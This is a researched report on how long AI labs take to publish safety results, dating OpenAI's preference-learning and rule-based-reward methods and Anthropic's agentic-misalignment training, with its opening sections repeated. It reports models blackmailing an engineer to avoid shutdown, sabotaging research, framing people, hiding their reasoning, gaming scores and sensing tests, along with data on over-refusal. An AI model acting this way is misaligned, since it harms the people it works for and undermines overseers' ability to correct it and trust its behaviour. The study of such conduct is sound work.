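# Delay between internal safety results and their public release at AI labs

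## What counts as a delay between a safety result and its release?

Safety researchers at companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often have a result for months before anyone outside the company can read about it. The disclosure lag is the time from a company's first internal use or knowledge of a result to the result's public release. Regulators, academics and rival companies rely on what has been published, so a long lag leaves them judging today's models with older knowledge. Past lags are also one of the few clues outsiders have to how much a company knows now but has not yet published.

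### Safety results and the forms they take

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions helpfully and decline dangerous requests. Many safety results are methods for this second stage. One such method is preference learning, which trains a model on judgements about which of its answers is better. In its main form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The purpose, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is to align models better with human values and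 intentions.

Other results are tools for examining a model. Interpretability researchers try to read what a model represents internally, as opposed to what it writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes between reading and answering, into English text.

A result can also be bad news about a model. Developers run alignment assessments, usually before release, to check whether a model has goals or behavior they do not want. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem of agentic misalignment came up in one such assessment of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

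It isn't always clear whether a result counts as a safety result. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, by a participant in a training programme for safety researchers, gives RLHF as the hard case. Its inventors meant it to align models, and it then made commercial chatbots possible. A company that withholds such a method is holding back both a safety technique and a trade secret, and people will judge the delay differently depending on which they have in mind.

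Much of what the public learns about a particular model comes from its system card, the report on capability and safety tests that a developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, for example, covers topics from coding ability to user wellbeing, and its alignment assessment includes sabotage capability, evaluation awareness (whether the model can tell that it is being tested) and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). David Robinson led the writing of the equivalent reports at OpenAI and oversaw them for 12 launches before he resigned in 2026. His resignation essay, quoted at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* by the blogger thezvi, describes them as reports "published with each major launch". This timing delays the release of results even when nobody intends it to. If a team finds a flaw in March and the model ships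 in June, the card reports the flaw three months later, and if the model never ships, there may be no card to report it in.

Methods and tools more often come out as a blog post or a preprint (a paper put online before peer review), sometimes with code, and the amount of detail varies widely. A first mention is the first public statement that a method or finding exists, without enough detail to reproduce it. A full release gives outsiders enough to reproduce or test the result. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic released the natural language autoencoders with a post, a paper, training code, an online demonstration and trained versions for several open models. I would call that a full release of the method, though outsiders still can't rerun Anthropic's own audits because they don't have access to Claude's internals.

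## What counts as a delay between a safety result and its release?

Safety researchers at companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often have a result for months before anyone outside the company can read about it. The disclosure lag is the time from a company's first internal use or knowledge of a result to the result's public release. Regulators, academics and rival companies rely on public results, so a long lag leaves them judging today's models with older knowledge. Past lags are also one of the few clues outsiders have to how much a company knows now but has not published.

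### Safety results and the forms they take

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Its developer then trains it to answer questions helpfully and decline dangerous requests. Many safety results are methods for this second stage. One is preference learning, which trains a model on judgements about which of its answers is better. In its main form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns from the comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the purpose as better alignment with human values and intentions.

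Other results are tools for examining a model. Interpretability research tries to read what a model represents internally, as opposed to what it writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, describes a tool that turns activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes between reading and answering, into English text.

A result can also be bad news about a model. Developers look for such results in alignment assessments, which are investigations, usually done before release, into whether a model pursues goals or behaves in ways they do not want. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that the problem of agentic misalignment came up in the assessment of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

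It isn't always clear whether a result counts as safety research. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, by a participant in a training programme for safety researchers, gives RLHF as a hard case. Researchers intended it as a way to align models, and it then made commercial chatbots possible. A company that withholds such a method is withholding both a safety technique and a trade secret, and people will judge the delay differently depending on which they have in mind.

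Much of what the public learns about a particular model comes from its system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report capability and safety tests. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, for example, covers sabotage capability, evaluation awareness (whether the model can tell that it is being tested) and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries of its cards on its Transparency Hub. David Robinson oversaw the equivalent reports at OpenAI for 12 launches before he resigned in 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him describing them as "published with each major launch". This timing creates unintended delays. If a team finds a flaw in March and the model ships in June, the finding is not published until June, and if the model never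 ships, there may be no card to report it in.

Methods and tools more often come out as a blog post or a preprint (a paper put online before peer review), sometimes with code. These vary widely in detail. A first mention is the first public statement that a method or finding exists, without enough detail to reproduce it. A full release gives outsiders enough to reproduce or test the result. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic released a post, a paper, training code and an online demonstration of its natural language autoencoders, along with trained versions for several open models. This was a full release of the method, though outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's audits because they don't have access to Claude's internals.

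Sometimes the press mentions a safety result before the company does. On November 24, 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a warning, based on more than two dozen sources, about models the two companies had not released. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some of those models had concealed how they arrived at their answers. The public learns from such a report that a finding exists, but outsiders get no test they can rerun.

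### Four dates and one invented example

A safety method has four relevant dates: when researchers first show that it works, when the company first uses it on a real product, when the public first hears of it, and when the full release comes. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to flatter users less. In January 2024, its researchers show on a small test model that a new training method works. In October 2024, the company applies the method to the model it is about to sell. That model goes on sale in January 2025, and one sentence of its system card mentions new training against flattery. In July 2025, the researchers publish a paper with code.

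| Lag measured from | To the first mention (January 2025) | To the full release (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Result obtained (January 2024) | 12 months | 18 months |
| First use on a product (October 2024) | 3 months | 9 months |

A company spokesman could describe the delay as three months and a critic as 18, both using correct dates, because they are measuring different periods. For 18 months, the company knew something that no outsider could test. For nine of those months, it also relied on the method for a commercial model. A finding about a failure has no first use, so the relevant date is the day the flawed model reached users. It matters whether they heard about the flaw before or after they started relying on the model.

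Both starting dates, the date of the result and the date of first use, are less exact than they look in the table. Researchers rarely obtain a result on one particular day. Anthropic, for example, tries to corroborate findings from its autoencoders by independent methods before fully trusting them, so a finding could be dated from the first suggestive output or from the later confirmation. First use is hard to date because companies also run models that only their own staff can use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) covers both models that are used inside a company before going on sale and models that are only ever used internally, perhaps to help the legal department or the company's own researchers. If the invented company had tried its method on a staff-only assistant in April 2024, the lag from first use to full release would be 15 months if the assistant counts as a product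 and 9 if it doesn't.

### How outsiders date internal work

The easiest evidence is an explicit statement by the company, and its exact wording matters. In its May 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that it had "already used" the autoencoders in the pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. This puts the first use no later than the earlier audit, but the tool could have been a month or a year old by then. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. This is firmer evidence because it dates the start of the practice.

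Companies choose whether to make statements like these, and outsiders mostly have to take them on trust. Companies also tend to mention the impressive uses and leave out the early prototype. If a paper has no such statement, a reader may assume, perhaps wrongly, that the company finished the work shortly before publishing it.

The release dates of the models in a paper provide a second way to estimate the delay. If a company used a method to build a model, it had the method before it released that model. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's companion post to the paper by Kutasov and colleagues, attributes Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate to training on synthetic honeypots, which are artificial scenarios that give a model an opening to misbehave. Anthropic therefore had that training method before Sonnet 4.5 came out, and the time from the model's release to the paper's is a minimum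 for the lag from first use to full release. For the flattery method, an outsider using this reasoning would estimate a delay of at least 6 months (January to July 2025). The true delay was 9 months from first use and 18 months from the day the researchers had the result.

It is harder for outsiders to date experiments run on a finished model. The experiments cannot predate the model, but they can predate its release. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the major models spend months inside their companies before release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, criticises labs in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) for developing models in secret and announcing them only at release. An experiment on a model released in February could date from the previous autumn.

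The models used in a paper can help date the work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and uses Opus 4.5 to write summaries for the first stage of training. The training recipe in the paper therefore cannot be older than Opus 4.5, though the underlying idea can. The use of Haiku 3.5, the oldest model, is little evidence of when the work was done, because researchers can return to an old model at any time. Some papers don't name the model. Anthropic has credited one of its mathematical results to "an unreleased research version of Claude", which has no release date to compare.

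Most of these errors make the delay look shorter than it was. A team that got its result on an old model and repeated it on the newest one just before publishing will seem to have published quickly to anyone who counts from the repeat. One common error makes the delay look longer. A company may put a crude version of a method into a product and spend the next year making it much better, so counting from the crude version overstates how long the company had the version it published.

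Outside assessors with inside access may soon provide better dates for internal safety results. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces terms that give Apollo a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and to records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Those records are presumably dated. But OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff, such as a researcher's memory of when something first worked, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

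### Lag, lead, and results that never come out

A lab's lead over the open field is the time between its getting a result and outsiders reaching it independently. A long disclosure lag does not show that the lab was ahead of everyone else. Suppose a university group had published the flattery method in March 2024, two months after the company's researchers got it to work. The company's lead would be two months, but its disclosure lag to full release would still be 18 months.

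If no outsider had found the method by July 2025, the company's lead would have been at least 18 months. Its full length would be unknowable, because once the company's paper was out, no one could observe when outsiders would have found the method on their own. We can therefore infer a lead from a lag only if we also know what outsiders had at the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that while they were doing their work, another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a closely related approach, which uses one model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from those words. Anthropic's lead on the basic idea was therefore probably short. Its lead on the result as a whole may have been longer, because Anthropic developed the method on its largest models and tested it as an auditing tool. How long a lead lasted depends on how narrowly one describes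 the result. A lead over rival labs can also shrink without publication, because breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", according to a former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*.

A result that is never released has no delay to measure. The unreleased stock is the set of results a lab holds at a given date and will release later, so it excludes results the lab will never release. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds apart at the time, and the lab itself may not have decided. Collections of papers don't help, because they include only released work. The dataset behind *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), for example, has 1,178 safety and reliability papers drawn from 9,439 released papers on generative AI. The difficulty is worst for models used only inside a lab. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts systems on the market, whose capabilities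 the public hears about at launch or soon after, with internal systems, for which it is unclear whether anyone carries out the same assessment.

Staff accounts differ on how much safety work is never published. Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, has said that OpenAI does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes both, and they may both be right because they were describing different work. French-Owen mainly meant practical work that seldom leads to a paper, on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Gao meant a smaller, more academic kind of research, and he added that his own freedom to publish might not be typical.

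## How long were preference-learning methods in use before they were published?

Preference learning is easier to date than most safety work because companies use it to build products with well-known release dates. Most of the documented cases from 2021 to 2025 come from OpenAI, which wrote up several of its methods and sometimes said when it had first used them. At face value, its dates give lags of one year to 20 months. These figures are only right if the product used the same method as the paper, which wasn't always true.

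### InstructGPT, 2021 to 2022

In January 2021, OpenAI gave some customers of its API (the service through which developers send text to its models) an early version of InstructGPT. OpenAI had made this family of models by training GPT-3, its main language model at the time, to follow instructions. On January 27, 2022, it announced in the post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT had become the default on the API, and outlined the training. The full paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), came out on March 4. Counting from January 2021, the delay was 12 months for the post and 13 or 14 months for the paper.

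Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher, told VentureBeat that about half of the company's API traffic already went through InstructGPT before it became the default.

OpenAI's researchers trained the models in the paper in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Third, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. They could then repeat the last two steps, with people ranking the improved model's answers.

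The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and it sometimes accepted false premises in a question. OpenAI also warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse.

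The training also made the models worse at some standard academic tasks, such as translation from French, an effect the researchers called an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the third step removed most of the loss. A company learns this kind of practical detail by trying a method at scale, and outsiders have to rediscover it unless the company publishes it.

### What OpenAI had withheld

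The basic RLHF method was published years before OpenAI put any of its alignment research into a product, which by its own account first happened with InstructGPT. In its January post, OpenAI called RLHF "an existing technique" and cited papers going back to 2017, when researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2020, OpenAI had used it to train models to summarize text.

OpenAI had kept back the evidence that the method worked on ordinary customers' requests, the adjustments that made it work well, and the requests themselves. The requests seem to have mattered a great deal, and OpenAI's lead in data lasted longer than its lead in ideas. In September and October 2021, other researchers released FLAN and T0, two models trained to follow instructions on collections of academic tasks. The idea of training a model on instructions was therefore public within nine months of OpenAI's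 first deployment, well before OpenAI's own paper. But when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, the results were slightly worse than those of its own model trained only on demonstrations. InstructGPT beat that demonstration model in 73% of comparisons, while the T0 and FLAN versions won 27% and 30% against it.

The January 2021 models also didn't use RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the earlier models on the API learned from demonstrations only. The lag of 13 or 14 months therefore runs from the first use of step one to the publication of all three steps. The paper's reinforcement learning must have happened after January 2021, because all 31,000 of its prompts came from API customers using the earlier InstructGPT models, and OpenAI could not have collected them before deploying those models. It is unknown how long OpenAI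 had the complete method before publishing it, but it was less than 14 months.

### The method customers actually got

The models that became the default in January 2022 also differed from those in the paper. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its post that it had trained them with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication. Few people seem to have noticed. VentureBeat's report on the launch presented RLHF as the method behind the new default models and quoted Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the open research group EleutherAI, who called InstructGPT "one of the first applications of RLHF to an actual consumer-facing thing".

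The misunderstanding later affected safety research. A writer on the forum LessWrong had studied odd behavior in text-davinci-002, one of the API's InstructGPT models, and attributed it to RLHF. The behavior included mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning to the same few kinds of answer. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the writer reported learning that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. By then, the writer had discussed the behavior as an effect of RLHF with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had corrected the mistake.

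OpenAI named the method in its documentation late in 2022. According to commenters on the LessWrong post who summarized the new page, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with "FeedME", fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. It had trained the newer text-davinci-003 with RLHF and PPO.

FeedME and RLHF both use human judgements. With FeedME, people's ratings select a fixed set of good answers, and the model learns to copy them. With RLHF, the model keeps producing new answers during training and learns from the scores a reward model gives them. One commenter argued that this difference could make RLHF more likely to push a model into narrow habits. FeedME may also depend on RLHF indirectly, because Leike said that the highly rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", some of which may have been trained with RLHF.

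On this account, text-davinci-003 was the earliest API model that outsiders could identify as trained with the paper's full method. It appeared more than half a year after the paper, so the method was published before its first identifiable use in the API. FeedME, by contrast, was already in wide use by January 2022, when OpenAI disclosed that the two methods differed but mentioned FeedME only as an unnamed variant in a footnote that most readers missed. OpenAI defined FeedME late that year in a single sentence. That definition falls short of a full release because it doesn't give the amount of data or say which models produced the data.

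### GPT-4 and rule-based rewards, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and launched it seven months later, on March 14, 2023. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted that day, refers to six months of aligning the model. The system card also gives six months, for "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", and lists concern about a race between developers as one reason for taking that long.

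Anything the researchers learned about GPT-4 in those months stayed inside the company, or with its testers, until launch. For example, they found that after RLHF, an early version of the model refused harmless requests and hedged too much. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released with the model, describes this problem and one of the main tools used against it, the rule-based reward model.

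The tool is a copy of GPT-4 that grades answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI explained that it receives an answer, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the prompt. It then sorts the answer into one of the rubric's categories, such as a refusal in the desired style. The model being trained gets extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

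In July 2024, OpenAI published a longer account of rule-based rewards, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, writing that it had used the method since GPT-4's launch. The preprint, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* by Mu, Helyar and colleagues, followed in November 2024 and explains how to turn written rules into a number that can steer training.

The researchers first decide how the model should respond to each kind of request. It should refuse briefly if asked for help with a violent crime, refuse with sympathy if asked for methods of self-harm, and comply if the request is safe. They then break good and bad answers into simple true-or-false statements, which they call propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "judges the user". A language model grader reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules rank the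 combinations of propositions. For a request the model should refuse, a short apology without a lecture is ideal, an apology with a lecture is less good, and compliance is unacceptable.

The probabilities then go into a weighted sum, which the researchers add to the score from an ordinary reward model that has learned only about helpfulness:

Total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

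Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or the probability that an answer belongs to a class such as "ideal", and each w is a weight. There are about 20 of these terms for each kind of response. To set the weights, the researchers generate four answers of different quality to each of 6,700 prompts. They then search for weights that score every better answer at least one point above every worse one. The penalty on each pair is max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer), which is zero once the gap reaches one point.

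Suppose someone asks for instructions for making a bomb, and the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal 0.2, a refusal with a lecture 0.4 and the full instructions 2.0. (These numbers are invented.) On helpfulness alone, the worst answer ranks first. Adding a weight of −1.5 for "judges the user" and −4.5 for "complies" changes the totals to 0.2, −1.1 and −2.5, so the polite refusal ranks first and each gap is more than one point. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. If the company's policy changes, it can edit the rules and refit the weights without collecting thousands of new human ratings.

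Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One was trained only for helpfulness, one was also trained on safety data from human annotators, and one was trained with rule-based rewards. Researchers who didn't know which model had written each answer judged whether it was safe and whether it wrongly refused a harmless request. The F1 score averages the share of safe answers and the share of harmless requests not refused, and it falls quickly if either is low. The last column uses automatic grading on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

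| Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score | Safe answers on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The human data made the model safest but led it to refuse about one harmless request in seven. Rule-based rewards made it slightly less safe but almost eliminated these refusals, using only 518 answers labelled by people.

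The F1 scores need some care because the test had 283 harmless prompts and only 70 that called for a firm refusal, so the model with no safety training scored higher than the one with human safety data. The WildChat column separates the models far better, but its grader uses the same propositions that the researchers used in training, which could favor the rule-based model. With Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, the rates were 85.7%, 98.8% and 95.2%, in the same order but with narrower gaps. The human baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been. After the first training run on human data, the model refused every harmless prompt in the test set because the annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals, and the researchers had to repair the data.

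### How much was already public in 2023?

OpenAI first mentioned rule-based rewards on the day it launched GPT-4, when it described the judge, the rubric and the two kinds of extra reward, so the lag to first mention was zero. The lag was 16 months to the July 2024 post and 20 months to the November preprint. The July post credits "additional authors of the paper", so a version of the paper probably existed by then. If OpenAI put that version online with the post, the full release came in July.

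OpenAI later wrote that it had developed the method for GPT-4, and the 2023 version used GPT-4 as the judge, so the method is unlikely to have been in use much before the summer of 2022. If first internal use is dated to August 2022, the delay until the July 2024 post was 23 months, compared with 16 months from the launch.

These figures probably overstate how long OpenAI had the exact method before publishing it. In OpenAI's 2023 account, the judge sorted whole answers using a multiple-choice rubric, with no worked examples in its instructions. In its 2024 account, the judge answered separate yes-or-no questions, with examples, and researchers fitted weights to the results. They had found that language models judge individual, specific points more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. OpenAI may have made this change at any time between the two accounts, and it used the same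 name for both versions when it claimed continuous use since launch. The published experiments also used a simplified policy covering only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so the paper isn't a complete record of what ran in ChatGPT.

For those 16 months, outsiders knew that a model was helping to train another model on when to refuse, but they couldn't judge how well the method worked because they didn't have the grader's accuracy figures, the comparison with human feedback or the code. The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. On the 518 labelled answers, a grader of about GPT-4's size was right 93.6% of the time. A model trained with about 0.5% as much computing power was right 74.8% of the time, and the smallest one 43.8%. A smaller company that copied the method from its 2023 description and used a weak grader could have rewarded the wrong answers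 without realizing it.

### Safe-completions, 2025

OpenAI published its next change of safety training much sooner after adopting it. With rule-based rewards, as with the refusal training before them, the model had to decide from the request whether to refuse or answer. This works badly for questions that could have a harmless or a dangerous purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the exact electrical current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework composition. The older model o3 treated the request as innocent and did the calculations. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

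The reward behind this change penalizes answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse violations. Safe answers earn reward for being helpful, and a refusal can earn some by giving an explanation and safe alternatives. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less severe. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, so that comparison alone can't isolate the method's effect, though OpenAI says controlled experiments gave similar results.

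OpenAI presents the method in this post as new in GPT-5, which it released on August 7, 2025. The post appears to be part of the launch, so there was probably almost no lag between the product and the first mention of the method. The lag from the first internal result was certainly longer, since even a finished model can wait months for release, as GPT-4 did for seven. Three people credited on the post, Alec Helyar, Alex Beutel and Andrea Vallone, also co-wrote the rule-based rewards paper, which explained that method about 16 months after the product's release.

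| Method | First use on a product | Lag to first mention | Lag to full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (early InstructGPT) | January 2021 | 12 months (January 27, 2022) | 13 to 14 months (March 4, 2022) |
| RLHF as in the InstructGPT paper | Late 2022, the earliest identified | None, as publication came first | None, as publication came first |
| FeedME | By January 27, 2022 | None visible (a footnote that day) | One-sentence definition after most of a year |
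| Rule-based rewards | March 14, 2023 | None (same day) | 16 months (July 2024) or 20 (November 2024) |
| Safe-completions | August 7, 2025 | Apparently none | Launch post gives the design without code |

The 12-month figure for early InstructGPT is a generous estimate of the delay, because customers in the trial knew the models existed and OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on their prompts. But OpenAI had not publicly explained how it made the models.

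### Published ideas and OpenAI's lead

OpenAI's lead was probably shorter than its publication lag of 16 or 20 months, because other groups had already published the two main ideas behind rule-based rewards. Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, used a reward model trained to detect when an answer broke a written rule. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited Sparrow as related work, so the use of explicit rules was public before GPT-4 was. Sparrow's weakness was that it relied on people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations.

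Anthropic's Constitutional AI supplied the other idea, using a model as the judge. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, the constitution, and had a model compare answers against these principles. The comparisons replaced some of the human rankings used to train the reward model in RLHF. Mu and colleagues treat Constitutional AI as the best-known earlier method of this kind and say theirs differs in two ways. Their rules specify even the tone of a refusal, whereas a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. They also use the grader's judgement directly in reinforcement learning, because a reward model trained on examples can lose some of the rules' detail.

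OpenAI's private advantage here was therefore probably the combination of detailed rules, a machine judge, weights that balance safety against helpfulness, and experience running all of it on a commercial model. During 2023, another lab could have assembled much of this from published work, but it would have needed a grader close to GPT-4's level to get similar results.

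## How late were the alignment-training methods of 2025 and 2026 published?

Several of Anthropic's recent safety methods are meant for models that act on their own, for example by sending emails or running code. On May 8, 2026, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios much like the blackmail test it used to check them. Both models had been on sale for at least six months, Sonnet 4.5 since September 2025 and Haiku 4.5 since October. Anthropic had disclosed part of this when it released Sonnet 4.5, but in a place where readers were unlikely to connect it with the model's blackmail score.

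### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

In one version of the test, the model handles email at a fictional organization. It learns from the messages that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him, or do its job and accept the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to the shorter post Anthropic published alongside the research.

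The researchers considered three explanations for this behavior: Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, it might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the model fell back on habits from the text it first learned from. They now think the last explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without any examples of a model using tools such as email. When the prompt placed the model in a fictional organization, the model seems to have treated it as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in science fiction often do.

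In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under a randomly chosen name than under the name Claude, which suggests that its safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. The researchers also ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's usual safety training on a smaller model. Its misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off early, as one would expect if the training didn't generalize to this kind of situation.

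### Training on scenarios like the test

The researchers first tried training directly against the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They collected Claude's responses, kept about 10,000 in which it resisted, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed a model behaving well in a very similar situation.

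Better answers made a much bigger difference. While generating the examples, the researchers added a passage to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The most effective passage told the model to be open about its uncertainty, to oppose deception, and to argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. The researchers deleted the passage before training, so the model learned to give such answers without being told to. The original answers had often ignored the unethical option, while the new ones explained why it was wrong. Training on the new answers cut misconduct to about 3%.

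| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct only | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, scaled up | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

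(A token is a word or a piece of one.)

The last row comes from a different kind of data, conversations in which the user faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model gives advice. The model never has to act, and nobody threatens to shut it down. Yet this data matched the largest set of test-like scenarios while using about 1/28 as much text.

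The researchers divided Claude's constitution, the document describing the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, into sections. For each section, Claude drafted a related user request, improved the request, wrote an answer, and rewrote the answer with that section to refer to. The final rewrite mattered most, since misconduct was 19% without it instead of about 1%. Skipping the improvement of the requests raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

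The researchers also published examples of the model's reasoning before and after this training. Before the training, the model, given the goal of serving American interests, reasoned that blackmail was an ethical gray area but that being decommissioned would stop it from pursuing that goal. Afterward, it listed five options, including blackmail, and decided to comply because the organization's leadership had made a legitimate decision.

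The effects of the two kinds of data differed most clearly on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader test in which other AI models play out a wide range of situations and score how the model behaves. Training on difficult advice improved Sonnet 4's results and produced the best overall score of the models the researchers compared, while training on test-like scenarios brought no improvement. The researchers concluded that training on data close to a test is risky because it can hide a problem without doing much to solve it.

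### What Anthropic told readers in 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 presents the model's results on blackmail tests as a large improvement. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from its expanded set of blackmail, sabotage and framing tests on each model. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice, while Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 regularly crossed ethical lines. In the same passage, Anthropic warned that the new model more often suspected it was being tested, which made its behavior in realistic settings harder to predict. Anthropic did not mention there that it had trained the model on similar scenarios.

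The card did contain this information, but in separate places. Near the start, Anthropic described a new safety training process with revised specifications, data and algorithms. In the chapter on evaluation awareness, it said it expected the model's suspicion of tests to be related to wider safety training on behaviors broadly similar to some of those tested. On page 89, in a list of data for an interpretability study, it described a set of "synthetic honeypots" as coming "from a distribution very similar to ones we used in training".

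That last sentence was the first mention of the method. It was probably in the card from the start, because the card's only listed revision corrects an author's name in a footnote, and thezvi's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* discussed the card the day after the model's release. But the card lists the blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime tests as separate sets, without a similar note. Anthropic's later explanation of the near-zero blackmail rate made clear that these headline tests were not independent of the training data. From the card alone, a careful reader could reasonably have concluded that they were, and that only the honeypots were close to it.

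### How the missing detail changes the scores

Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those in the test. Its score shows that it had learned to behave well in stories about threatened AI assistants, but is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation where it could gain from misconduct. In a later comparison by Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on the test-like scenarios.

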